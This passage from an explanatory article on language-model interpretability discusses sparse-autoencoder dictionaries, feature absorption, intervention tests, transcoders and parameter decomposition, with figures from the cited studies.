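It can also make an entry less reliable. In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found an entry for words beginning with S that did not activate on "short". A separate entry for "short" represented the first letter instead. Removing that entry's contribution sharply reduced how strongly the model favored the correct first letter, while removing any other entry's had little effect. This problem, called absorption, leaves unexplained gaps in a general feature, and it affected up to about 35% of the cases tested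 in a sweep of dictionaries.

Larger dictionaries sometimes find new information. Leask and colleagues reduced a smaller dictionary's error by about 10% by adding entries from a larger one. But they also trained a second dictionary on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary. With only 2,304 entries, about four of them active at a time, it explained 55% of the variance in those vectors, so many of the original entries seem to be combinations of a smaller set of vectors. The 12 million live entries for Claude 3 Sonnet could include many duplicates and conjunctions while still missing most of the model's features.

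### Evidence that a network uses a feature

Repeating the analysis on an untrained copy of the network is a simple first check. In one study of chess-playing models, probes for castling rights scored 0.89 out of 1 even on a model with random weights, because castling rights can be partly predicted from the move number. If a probe can read a conjunction equally well before training, being able to read it afterward is not evidence that the model learned it.

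Showing that a network uses a feature requires an intervention. For A AND B, a researcher can change the readout of the conjunction while keeping the readouts of A and B fixed, then measure whether later layers and the final output change. Removing A or B isn't enough, because the network may use each one separately.

A part of a concept's vector that contains little of the variance can still strongly affect a model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues, who found directions in which small changes to a model's activations made particular words more likely. They split each concept's vector into a part made from 16 of these directions and a remainder. The first part contained 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it with the corresponding part of another concept put that other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for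 swapping the remainder.

The same issue affects feature counts. Braun and colleagues (2024) found that an ordinary autoencoder used 593 entries for a cluster around one high-variance direction. Interfering with that direction barely changed the model's output, except at the first token. An autoencoder trained mainly to preserve the output used two entries for it.

An intervention can also mislead if it puts the network in an unnatural state. Researchers often test a circuit, a proposed set of interacting parts, by replacing everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) applied this test to small models with known mechanisms. In some cases, the true circuit scored lower than a circuit that reproduced the intact model's behaviour less well.

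### Transcoders

Another approach describes what a layer computes instead of what it holds. A transcoder looks like a sparse autoencoder, but it takes a layer's input and predicts the layer's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, accurate and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

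Transcoders make it easier to trace effects on later layers. If feature i has strength hᵢ and decoder vector dᵢ, its direct contribution to a later feature j with encoder vector eⱼ is

hᵢ⟨dᵢ, eⱼ⟩.

Only hᵢ depends on the input, so the second factor gives a fixed list of possible connections. But some of these connections are just interference between overlapping vectors. In one language model, Olah and colleagues found that intended connections and interference were similar in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

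The connections also belong to the transcoder, which may not compute things the way the model does. Researchers can partly check this by intervening on the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a case in which researchers replaced a transcoder's Texas feature with one for California, and the model then answered "Sacramento". A badly wrong transcoder would tend to predict effects that don't occur.

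*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders on known mechanisms. Transcoders recovered the vectors that true features add to a layer's output with an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for sparse autoencoders, and did better at both sparsity levels tested. This suggests that learning from the computation helps, but 0.71 is far from an exact match.

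Transcoders can also find the wrong mechanism. In 2025, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, described a toy example in which a transcoder's mechanism differed from that of a network that computes absolute values. Predicting each layer's output separately limits how far the two can differ. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers at once, have more freedom. In a toy model of logical operations, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that they can replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations. For example, a network might compute A AND B in one layer and combine the result with C in the next. A cross-layer transcoder could detect A, B and C at the start and write the answer directly to the later layer. Its output would be right, but its features would not include the intermediate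 result, A AND B.

It is also unclear how much transcoders reveal beyond individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how well transcoders for Gemma 3 models reproduce the effect of small changes to a layer's input. In late layers, features that closely match single neurons accounted for nearly all of the agreement, and the layer's own neurons did better than the transcoders. Either much of this computation is not in superposition, or the transcoders miss the part that is.

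### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. Braun and colleagues designed their disputed 100-function network to test the first version of the method. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced that version because it needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. Both versions recovered the known mechanisms of toy models, some of which had features in superposition.

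The 2026 version by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues splits every weight matrix into components that each read one direction and write another. A separate function estimates which components matter on each input. Training then searches for the most damaging way to partly or fully switch off the unimportant components, and requires the output to stay the same.

This requirement discourages splitting a component into narrower ones. Suppose ten narrow components each did the whole job, but on different inputs, and only one was marked as important at a time. The other nine would have to be harmless whether on or off, but switching them on would make the output far too large.

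The researchers tested this on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. When they raised the number of available components from about 19,000 to 156,000, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders on the same model, the number in use grew nearly in proportion to dictionary size. The component count is therefore a better candidate for a property of the model, because it barely changed with a setting the researchers chose.

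The model has about 28 million weights outside its word embeddings, or roughly 4,000 per component. By the earlier bit count, those weights could specify about 20 million ANDs. This is consistent with Adler and Shavit, because a component is a different kind of unit from an AND and can take part in many computations. A feature count therefore depends heavily on the unit being counted.

The decomposition is also far from exact. With only the components marked as important, the model performs about as well as it would after 8 to 12% of its training. A short search for harmful combinations finds some that change the model's predictions moderately, but a search of 160 steps or more finds some that make them useless. The components gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders trained in the usual way, but not when both methods were trained for the same objective.

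Scaling up is also difficult. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) asked a language model to pick the odd one out of five text examples, four of which activated the same component. For Bushnaq and colleagues' components on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, the language model was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing. It was right 62% of the time for components from a new method, which ties each component to a feature in the activations. The new method also worked on a model with 8 billion parameters. But it drops the requirement that unimportant components be harmless in any combination, so it may bring back the splitting that this requirement prevents.

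### What a partial dictionary can do

Many uses of a dictionary don't require it to be complete. To detect or steer one behaviour, a researcher needs only an entry that works for that behaviour, and can test that entry directly. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary had an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to mentions of the bridge in different languages and to pictures of it.

Explaining a model's behaviour on a narrow task can also take fewer dictionary entries than neurons. Marks and colleagues found that about 100 entries accounted for most of a small language model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. The circuits they interpreted were smaller and explained much less, and the model broke down without the part of its activations that the dictionaries didn't capture.

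When researchers already know which concept they want, simpler methods often work better. Wu and colleagues found that dictionaries were not competitive with prompting, fine-tuning and simple probes for steering and detecting concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers using dictionary entries did worse on average than ordinary ones, even with scarce or noisy data, though they did better on some datasets. The case for dictionaries is therefore strongest when nobody knows what to look for. An entry can suggest a concept, and the researcher can then build and test a detector for it. The test should include inputs that don't activate the entry because, for example, an entry for words beginning with S may not respond to "short".
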